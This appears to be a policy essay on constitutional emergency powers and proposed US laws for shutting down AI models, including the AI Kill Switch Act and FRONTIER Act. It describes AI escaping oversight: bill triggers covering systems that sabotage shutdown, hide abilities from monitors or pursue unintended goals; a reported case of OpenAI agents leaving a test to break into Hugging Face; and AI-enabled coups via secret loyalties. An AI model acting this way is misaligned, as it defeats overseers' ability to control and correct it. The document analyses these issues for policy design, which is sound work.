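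They also thought that having a special procedure would create pressure to use it. If terrorists killed a dozen people in a shopping mall, few politicians would want to tell the victims' families that the attack was too small to count as an emergency. And if there were one attack every five years, with six months of emergency after each, the country would spend a tenth of its time under emergency rule.

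The voting rule might not work as Ackerman hoped. Tribe and Gudridge drew on research suggesting that people who already agree tend to become more extreme as they deliberate, and that doubters may give way to a growing majority. Repeated votes could therefore produce the larger majorities the rule requires. This could happen, but there is some evidence against it: after the attacks of September 2001, consent to emergency measures fell as time passed and people lost trust in the government.

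A more basic problem with Ackerman's plan is that it offers broad powers for a short time, while much useful work against terrorism, such as translating and comparing intelligence, is continuous and does not need such powers. Tribe and Gudridge thought the country might instead need narrow powers permanently. They thought Ackerman most feared a second attack soon after the first, which would destroy public confidence in the government. His plan suits that danger better than a threat that lasts for years.

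South Africa comes closest to Ackerman's rule. Its National Assembly can extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority of its members (201 of 400), but every later extension needs 60 per cent (240). No government has tested this rule. In March 2020 ministers instead declared a "state of disaster" and kept it in place for 750 days, under an ordinary law that let a single minister extend it month by month without a vote.

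### Gross's alternative: breaking the law openly

Ackerman wanted to write emergency powers into law so that the law could also limit them. In *Chaos and Rules*, Gross (2003) feared that any law broad enough to cover a catastrophe would later spread into normal life. He accepted that officials facing a catastrophe will do whatever they think necessary, even if the law forbids it. He proposed that they break the law openly and let the public judge them afterwards.

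His example is a suspect who has hidden a large bomb in a shopping mall and refuses to say where. Gross would keep an absolute ban on torture. If the police were certain that only torture would save thousands of lives, they might use it anyway, but his model would then require the following:

1. The officers admit publicly what they did and that it was illegal.
2. The public, or its representatives, decide whether to approve.
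3. If they refuse, the officers may lose their jobs, go to prison or have to pay damages.
4. If they approve, they may protect the officers from punishment, but the ban stays in place for the next case.

Approval could come through a law protecting officials from lawsuits, a pardon, a jury's refusal to convict, or the re-election of the leader responsible. In a similar US case, the Supreme Court in 1804 held a naval captain, George Little, personally liable for seizing a ship on presidential orders that went beyond the law. Congress later paid the damages for him but did not make such seizures legal.

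Uncertainty about being pardoned is supposed to deter officials from breaking the law. An officer who expects a pardon might still hesitate because she could be wrong, while one who acts under a broad emergency law takes no such risk. Gross also wanted citizens to accept their share of responsibility, since they are making a choice even if they do nothing about a crime an official has admitted.

Gross discussed several objections to his own model. People may lose respect for the law if their government breaks it. Officials who break the law once and go unpunished may do it again, and may claim that the emergency has not ended. Nothing in the model can force them to confess. He also discussed the objection that politics will nearly always favour a popular leader over an unpopular minority.

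The greatest weakness of Gross's model for surveillance is that it requires officials to confess. People rarely know that someone has read their messages, whereas torture victims can complain. The press revealed the NSA's secret programmes, and Congress still protected the telephone companies from lawsuits in 2008, giving its approval without the honesty that Gross required. The model would also work badly if the public decided too soon. Consent to emergency measures was highest just after past attacks, so a leader would have the best chance of being forgiven by confessing immediately, while people were still afraid.

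### The National Emergencies Act

American law takes almost the opposite approach to Ackerman's plan, because Congress must act to end an emergency rather than to extend it. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933, and that about 470 legal provisions gave the president extra powers during an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The president must now name the laws he is relying on, and an emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. Originally, Congress could also end an emergency by a vote of both chambers that the president could not veto.

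In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress could not overrule the executive without giving the president a chance to veto the decision. Since 1985 Congress has therefore had to pass a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A president can keep an emergency going with the support of only 34 senators, whereas he would need 80 under the highest threshold Ackerman proposes.

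Congress tested the procedure in 2019, after President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Congress ended the Covid emergency in 2023, but President Biden signed the resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later. The Covid emergency appears to be the only one of more than eighty emergencies under the act that Congress has ended.

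More than forty US national emergencies are still in force. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Jimmy Carter froze Iranian assets after the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. The total is evidence of how easily a yearly renewal becomes routine when the president both renews the powers and uses them. It is weaker evidence of repression at home, because most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, companies or individuals.

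The midterm elections of November 2026 show how much it matters whether Congress must vote to approve an emergency or to end it. Under present law, the new Democratic majorities would need the votes of at least 11 Republican senators, and perhaps 31 Republican representatives, to end an emergency that the president wanted to keep. If every emergency needed the approval of Congress, Democrats could block any new declaration on their own. Members of both parties have proposed that emergencies should end after thirty days unless Congress approves them.

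### Expiry dates in practice

Researchers seem to have done case studies of sunset clauses rather than international counts, so nobody knows what share of emergency laws expires on time. The cases suggest that an expiry date helps most when the government needs votes from people it does not control.

An expiry date can do little to limit emergency powers if the executive can extend them without a legislative vote, as in Texas. *State of Emergency* notes that the Texas constitution gives the governor no extra powers in an emergency. An ordinary law does, through declarations that last thirty days and that the governor can renew. Greg Abbott renewed his Covid declaration every month from March 2020 until June 2023.

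Parliamentary votes to renew emergency powers can also become routine. After bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham in November 1974, the British Parliament took about a week to pass a law that let police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days without charge. The law was supposed to be temporary and needed regular renewal, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for a quarter of a century, then passed a permanent law in 2000. Terrorism in Northern Ireland continued for most of that time, so many of the renewals may have been reasonable. In 2006, the US Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act provisions that had expiry dates.

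After September 2001, Canada's parliament let police arrest people to prevent terrorism and let judges compel witnesses to testify, but set both powers to expire after five years. In 2007 a Conservative government without a majority asked for an extension and lost by 159 votes to 124. In 2013, when the Conservatives had a majority, parliament brought both powers back. Between the two votes, the balance of seats had changed much more than the threat had. In the United States, the lapse of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in June 2026 also came after members of the president's own party had broken with him.

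Expiry dates can force a government to bargain over renewing its emergency powers, and occasionally it loses. But a legislature may pass a dangerous law more readily if it believes the law is temporary. Expiry dates work better if the government must report how often it used each power and what the power achieved. Without these reports, legislators may be told only that an attack could follow if they vote against renewal.

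### Why governments break emergency rules

A rule can fail because a government ignores it, as happened in about 13 per cent of the declarations that Bjørnskov and colleagues studied. *State of Emergency* treats an emergency as unlawful if the government did not follow the rules for declaring it, exceeded its powers during it, or continued it beyond the maximum term. Surprisingly, governments were more likely to break the constitution where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the emergency.

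This may partly reflect how violations are counted. Suppose governments in two countries each declare 100 emergencies. In both countries, 10 lack the first chamber's approval, and another 5 have that approval but lack the second chamber's. If one country requires only the first chamber's approval and the other requires both, the country with the looser rule has 10 unlawful emergencies and the other has 15, even though their governments behaved the same way.

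Requiring the second chamber's approval could also change behaviour, because a president who expects the chamber to refuse, or to take weeks to meet, may act without it. Alternatively, a history of abuse may lead countries to write stricter rules. If delay is the problem, a constitution could let the government act at once and require both chambers to vote within a few days. If the result mainly reflects how abuses are counted, the extra rule does no harm and makes abuse easier to see.

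Earlier studies of emergency clauses also disagreed. Christian Davenport found in 1996 that governments were less repressive where the constitution mentioned emergencies, but Linda Camp Keith and Steven Poe found in 2004 that tighter limits on the executive were associated with more abuse of human rights. A country's written rules are probably too closely tied to its political history for a simple comparison to separate their effects.

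### Natural disasters as a test

Bjørnskov and Voigt tried to reduce this problem by studying natural disasters, which no government chooses. They looked at 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, using only years in which a disaster affected at least one person in a thousand. They compared how many people died under different emergency constitutions in disasters that affected similar numbers of people, accounting for national income, population and type of government.

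Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died where the constitution gives the executive greater powers in an emergency, the opposite of what we would expect if those powers helped governments save lives. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of the pattern. Governments may use such powers for purposes other than saving lives, or may silence the people who could tell them where help is needed.

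Rafael Trujillo misused emergency powers in this way after a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic in 1930, when he had just become president. *State of Emergency* describes how he used the disaster to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law, which helped him establish a dictatorship that lasted for decades.

But the study does not prove that the powers caused the deaths. The results were much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, which is odd if the harm comes from using emergency powers. Countries that grant generous powers may instead have governments that already handle disasters badly. Bjørnskov and Voigt checked that countries with more disasters had not written more generous constitutions, but this rules out only one alternative explanation.

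They also concluded that basic human rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare, especially after severe disasters. Their results for conflict are less clear, because they link easy declarations to less conflict in one place and to more intense conflict in another. Their findings on the powers themselves are stronger, because they fit evidence from Covid that governments declare emergencies more often when doing so gives them more power. The study at least gives reason to doubt the common belief that a government must be able to suspend rights to save lives.

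### When one party controls every check

Limiting the powers themselves has the widest statistical support, although all of it comes from comparing countries that differ in other ways. These limits also do not depend on a new vote during the crisis. Requiring legislative approval has good support from individual cases, especially South Korea's vote against martial law, but only where the legislature was independent of the leader. The case for requiring larger majorities for each extension, and for banning constitutional amendments during an emergency, is almost entirely theoretical.

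A legislative majority loyal to the leader can get around most procedural limits without breaking them. In February 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drugs and migration to justify tariffs on imports from Canada, Mexico and China. The National Emergencies Act lets members of Congress force a vote on ending an emergency after a set number of days. In March the Republican majority in the House passed a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count, so opponents could no longer use the act to force a vote there.

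Ackerman's plan would last longer, but not indefinitely. A party with two-thirds of the seats, as Orbán's had in Hungary, could win the first renewal but not the second, which requires 70 per cent. But two-thirds was enough to amend Hungary's constitution, so Orbán's party could have removed the rule. In the United States, Ackerman expected to put his plan in an ordinary law, which a later Congress could repeal.

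How parliament counts its votes also matters. When the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act in 1933, 83 per cent of those who voted supported it, enough to meet even Ackerman's highest threshold. But the 444 deputies in favour made up only 69 per cent of the 647 elected. The share of votes cast was higher because many opponents were in prison or in hiding. Measuring support as a share of all elected members, as South Korea does, removes one reason to arrest opponents.

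Courts and inquiries offer little protection once the ruling party appoints the people who run them. They may still create a record that a later government can use, if one ever replaces the ruling party. At that stage, the most useful limit may be one that takes effect without anyone's approval, such as a fixed end date for a term of office. The American constitution ends a president's term at noon on 20 January, with no exception for emergencies, and the country held its presidential election on time in 1864, during the Civil War. Germany's constitution, by contrast, extends parliament's term during a military emergency until six months after the emergency ends. A fixed date makes it harder for a leader to claim that staying in office is legal, but it works only if soldiers and officials stop obeying the leader once the date passes.

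## Safeguards for emergency powers over AI

Most countries wrote their emergency rules for wars, riots and floods. No American statute yet sets out when the government may switch off an AI model, though the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic to do so in June 2026. Members of Congress have since proposed several laws that would give the government clearer authority. Whether such a law would make abuse less likely depends mostly on how an order issued under it ends and who besides the president's appointees has a say.

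### The case for acting before a disaster

Officials who lack a suitable power in an emergency will probably stretch one meant for something else. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. Congress did not write export law to deal with dangerous models at home, so the law offers little guidance on how dangerous a model must be to justify a shutdown or when the shutdown should end. Legislators can settle both questions in a calm period. Because they don't yet know which company will cause the next disaster or who will be president, they also have less reason to write rules that favour anyone.

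A company can shut a model down safely only if it has prepared, for example by making sure a hospital using the model can switch to an older version. With better preparation, Anthropic might not have had to turn its models off for everyone in June.

One objection to standing powers is that a president can abuse them without ever invoking them. He could hint that a company's model looks dangerous until the company drops its objections to a surveillance contract. No court would review that threat, because the president would not have issued an order. The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic shows that this concern is realistic.

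A new law reduces the government's ability to improvise only if it also prevents the use of older powers instead. Otherwise the president can avoid the new power's limits by using older powers that lack them.

Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI systems. The result doesn't show that as many voters would support a government power to order shutdowns, since a person can want every company to be able to shut down its systems without wanting a cabinet secretary to decide when.

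### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, so the sponsors had drafted most or all of the bill before that news could have prompted it.

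The bill applies to a company that meets three conditions:

1. It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices.
2. It offers that system to others, for example through a website or a programming interface.
3. It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill would therefore not cover a new company with a very powerful model and few customers. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year, so it could widen the bill's reach without another vote in Congress.

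An order requires a "covered incident", which must have happened outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
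- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one of these requires any harm. Read literally, the last would include a customer service program that started flattering people to keep them talking. The secretary's response must be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out closing a company over flattery, but a secretary who wanted to intervene would often find a reason.

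In another respect, the trigger is too narrow, because the incident must already have occurred. The secretary could not act against a model that was about to help someone attack a power station. Lieu's office claims that the bill addresses the problem behind the June shutdown, but the emergency power would probably not have applied, because that shutdown was about what Anthropic's models might do.

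The secretary of homeland security decides, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. He must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but does not need their agreement. All of them serve the president, so consultation might catch a technical mistake but would be a weak defence against a president who wanted the order.

The secretary could then order the company to stop running the system, cut off users or shut it down completely. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed, which inspectors would verify. Fines could reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million for other violations. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the higher fine would be substantial but might not force it to comply. The attorney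 general could also ask a court to intervene.

A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The order stays in force while the secretary considers the request. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

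The bill's most serious omission is an end date. Orders do not expire, the secretary has no duty to lift one when the danger passes, and the power has no sunset clause. He must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require him to publish anything.

Another provision, which has received too little attention, requires companies to be able to suspend any account that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of an incident, or of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. After an incident, the secretary could order such suspensions. This power makes sense against a customer who is running an attack, but it could also cut off a newspaper or an opposition campaign that depends on the model. Only the company can use the bill's appeal procedure, so a suspended user would have to rely on general administrative law or the constitution.

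### Whether it would have reached Hugging Face

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in at Hugging Face began in an internal test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Both facts create difficulties for the bill, which excludes incidents in structured testing and covers companies based on the systems they offer to others.

The government could fairly argue that the bill's exclusion for testing does not cover the break-in. The bill defines red-teaming, in which people test a system by trying to make it misbehave, as taking place in a controlled environment. Hugging Face's computers were not part of OpenAI's controlled environment, so the agents had arguably left the test when they broke in. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and that the agents were still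 trying to solve the problem they had been given in the test.

The unreleased model is harder to deal with because it is unclear whether the emergency power covers it, even though OpenAI sells other systems that meet the bill's conditions. A court might take months to decide. Congress could fix both problems by covering internal use and ending the testing exclusion as soon as a system reaches a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part.

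### A narrower model, and its gaps

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, addresses several of these problems. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it. The bill covers a developer's internal use of a model and lets the commerce secretary act before any harm occurs if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident.

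| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that has happened | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary |
| Expiry | None | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Duty to lift the order | None | Yes, once the risk has passed |
| Report to Congress | Yes, with no deadline | Within three days |
| Publication | Not required | Final orders, with some redactions |
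| Vote in Congress | None | None |
| Replaces other powers | No | Yes, for this kind of risk |

The secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. It lapses after 45 days at most, and he cannot issue another on the same facts. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. He can renew it without limit, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date. One provisional order, one final order and three renewals could keep a model offline for 405 days without approval from anyone outside the executive.

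The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until a final order replaces it. A company can get a hearing within the department, where the secretary must show adequate evidence, but the secretary also chooses the hearing officer. An order as short as the June shutdown could have ended under this bill before a judge could consider whether the secretary had any good reason for it.

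The bill's best feature is that it would be the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop an order made under another law. Officials might get around this by giving another reason, such as keeping technology away from foreigners, though the bill also covers actions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk. A judge would have to determine the real reason.

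### Where the bills stand

| Proposal | What it would do | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let homeland security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Add incident reports and audits, and keep stricter state laws | Summary published on 19 November, without bill text |
| SAFE AI Act | Require safety plans and incident reports, and let the government stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger | Outline published on 19 November, without bill text |
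| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced AI development until a new department sets safety rules, and ban superintelligence | In committee in both chambers |

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Lieu wants his passed before then. If it lapses, he will have to start again in the next Congress, but he should have more influence there because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post in November. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes.

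*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, promises "targeted emergency authority" and due process. Those are the right aims, but the details of expiry and review will matter far more than how the outline describes the powers.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most drastic of the four. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that it would stop companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning systems above a certain size until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its rules. The pause would have no fixed end date, and a president could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty. Supporters might accept that risk because they think superintelligence could destroy or disempower humanity. A ban would also keep companies from building a tool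 that could make a ruler impossible to remove.

Proposals also disagree about state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's frontier AI law among the state laws that the July version of FRONTIER was meant to override. California's law makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Those reports would give a governor some information of her own if a president claimed there was an emergency. The July bill would instead have let state attorneys general receive some federal reports, while the revised version would leave stricter state laws in place.

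### Safeguards for the government's own AI

A shutdown power does not stop a government from misusing AI itself. A ruler who wanted to entrench himself would need AI to keep running. The Kill Switch Act applies only to operators with commercial revenue, and the July FRONTIER text excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Writing on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that no small group control the most capable systems, that developers look for secret loyalties in AI systems, and that AI in government obey the law.

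One way to spread control is to require several people to approve a dangerous action, such as giving an AI system access to the whole country's network traffic. Five people might hold digital keys, with three needed to proceed. If the president's appointees held two, they would need at least one outsider, perhaps a judge or an opposition leader. If each keyholder has a 90 per cent chance of being reachable within an hour, at least three will be available about 99 per cent of the time, but all five only 59 per cent of the time. These figures assume that each keyholder's availability is independent of the others', and an attack on the telephone network could cut off everyone at once. The arrangement also fails to spread control if one party chooses all five keyholders.

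Records are useful only if officials can't quietly change them. A system can add a short digital fingerprint to each entry in its log, calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new record, H is a function whose output changes unpredictably if its input changes at all, and hₙ is the new fingerprint. If a court and a congressional committee receive the latest fingerprint every hour, an official who later alters an old record will produce fingerprints that don't match theirs. The fingerprints can't reveal a command that was never logged, so the AI system would have to refuse any command without a log entry, and outside auditors would have to check that nobody had built a way around this requirement.

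Buying AI from several suppliers protects the government against a company that has hidden a loyalty in its model, since a rival's system can check that model's work. But it also makes each supplier easier to replace, which weakens any company that refuses to help with surveillance, as Anthropic did. Setting the same legal limits for all suppliers would reduce this problem.

The most ambitious safeguard is an AI system that refuses unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when users tell them to break it. The paper warns of AI "henchmen" that would commit crimes a human subordinate might refuse to commit. Some soldiers in Seoul hesitated to carry out martial law orders in December 2024, and a robot army designed to follow the law might resist unlawful orders more reliably.

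An AI system designed to refuse unlawful orders might also refuse lawful ones. Suppose it receives 10,000 orders during an emergency, of which ten are unlawful. If it refuses 95 per cent of the unlawful orders and mistakenly refuses 1 per cent of the lawful ones, about 100 of its 110 or so refusals will be wrong. Officials would soon demand an override, which they could then also use to force through the unlawful orders. Limiting refusals to a short list of plain violations, such as detaining legislators or stopping an election, would produce fewer mistakes but miss subtler abuses.

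A deeper objection to law-following AI is that formally lawful orders can also end a democracy. Hindenburg issued his decree after the Reichstag fire under his constitutional powers. An AI system that followed the law as officials understood it would have obeyed. To refuse, it would have needed its own theory of when law stops deserving obedience, and few people would want an army to make that judgment. A government that controls the model can also retrain it to accept whatever the government's lawyers approve. Law-following AI therefore needs independent courts and outside auditors, and cannot replace them.

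### Monitoring computers instead of people

After an AI attack, a government will want to know who else has dangerous systems. It could learn part of this by checking large computing facilities, without reading anyone's messages.

Training a frontier model is hard to hide. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 8,000 years to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. 30,000 such chips would take a little over three months and draw about 42 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. Inspectors can find a building that uses this much power from its electricity bill. They could require its owner to report the identity of very large customers, how many chips each one used, and for how long.

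In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a more exact check, in which chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of the training, and inspectors would test whether the training described in those records could have produced the fingerprints saved on a sample of chips. They could then verify that a company had kept to agreed limits, but only if they knew where nearly all the advanced chips were.

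Such a system would miss a good deal:

- **Running a model** takes far fewer chips than training one, and an attacker with a downloaded model may need only a single server.
- **Misuse of an approved model** looks like ordinary business from outside the data centre.
- **Better methods** reduce the computing needed. If the requirement fell to a third every year, the same training would need about 1,100 chips after three years instead of 30,000.

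Governments would still need warrants, informants and reports from AI companies to find people who misuse existing models. But these methods start with a suspect or a suspicious act, unlike network monitoring, which covers everybody. Computing records are also much less useful against political opponents, because few of them own as many as 30,000 chips. That protection would disappear if officials kept lowering the chip threshold until it covered small firms and campaign offices.

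### One emergency under two laws

In a hypothetical emergency, attackers use thousands of accounts on a commercial AI model to disable hospitals and power stations in three states, killing 200 people. A second group is preparing another attack with a free model running on a server in a private house.

Under either law, the homeland security secretary can suspend a named model immediately. The broad law also lets the secretary order "any measure necessary" to find dangerous AI, until he declares the danger over. The narrow law limits him to 14 days unless 60 per cent of all members in both chambers approve another 60 days. A judge must review each order within five days. Officials can demand records from data centres but need a warrant to read messages. They must delete what they collect within 30 days after the power ends, except evidence for trials.

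| Day | Broad law | Narrow law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary suspends the commercial model within three hours | The same |
| 1 | Telephone and internet companies start copying network traffic for the government | Data centres report their largest users of the model |
| 2 | Monitoring exposes the second group, and police arrest it | Police get a tip and a warrant but arrive too late, and an attack on a water plant kills 12 people |
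| 5 | The secretary also suspends a rival's model, and no judge reviews it | A judge upholds the first suspension but blocks one against the rival, whose model the attackers never used |
| 14 | No vote is needed | Congress approves 60 more days |
| 40 | The company fixes its model and the suspension ends, but monitoring continues | The company fixes its model and the suspension ends |
| 74 | Monitoring continues because free models are still available | The power lapses, and nobody asks for a renewal |
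| 104 | Analysts begin searching the traffic for organisers of a march over the hospital deaths | Officials finish deleting their records |
| 1,000 | The president narrowly loses an election | |
| 1,090 | A new secretary declares the danger over, and monitoring ends | |

The broad law saved 12 lives on day 2, and anyone who prefers the narrow law has to accept that loss of life or find a way to reduce it. The broad law's later monitoring prevented nothing in this scenario, though it would have looked much better if there had been a third attack on day 300. The power ended on day 1,090 only because the president lost an election, after nearly three years in which his officials could read his opponents' messages. With a slightly different result, the power would have remained in force.

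Congress could get most of the early benefit by adding one exception to the narrow law. For the first 72 hours, officials could, without a warrant, scan network traffic for the attack's technical pattern. They would then have to stop and delete everything unrelated to the attack. That would have exposed the second group in time. The president would probably ask for a fourth day, which would require a judge's approval.
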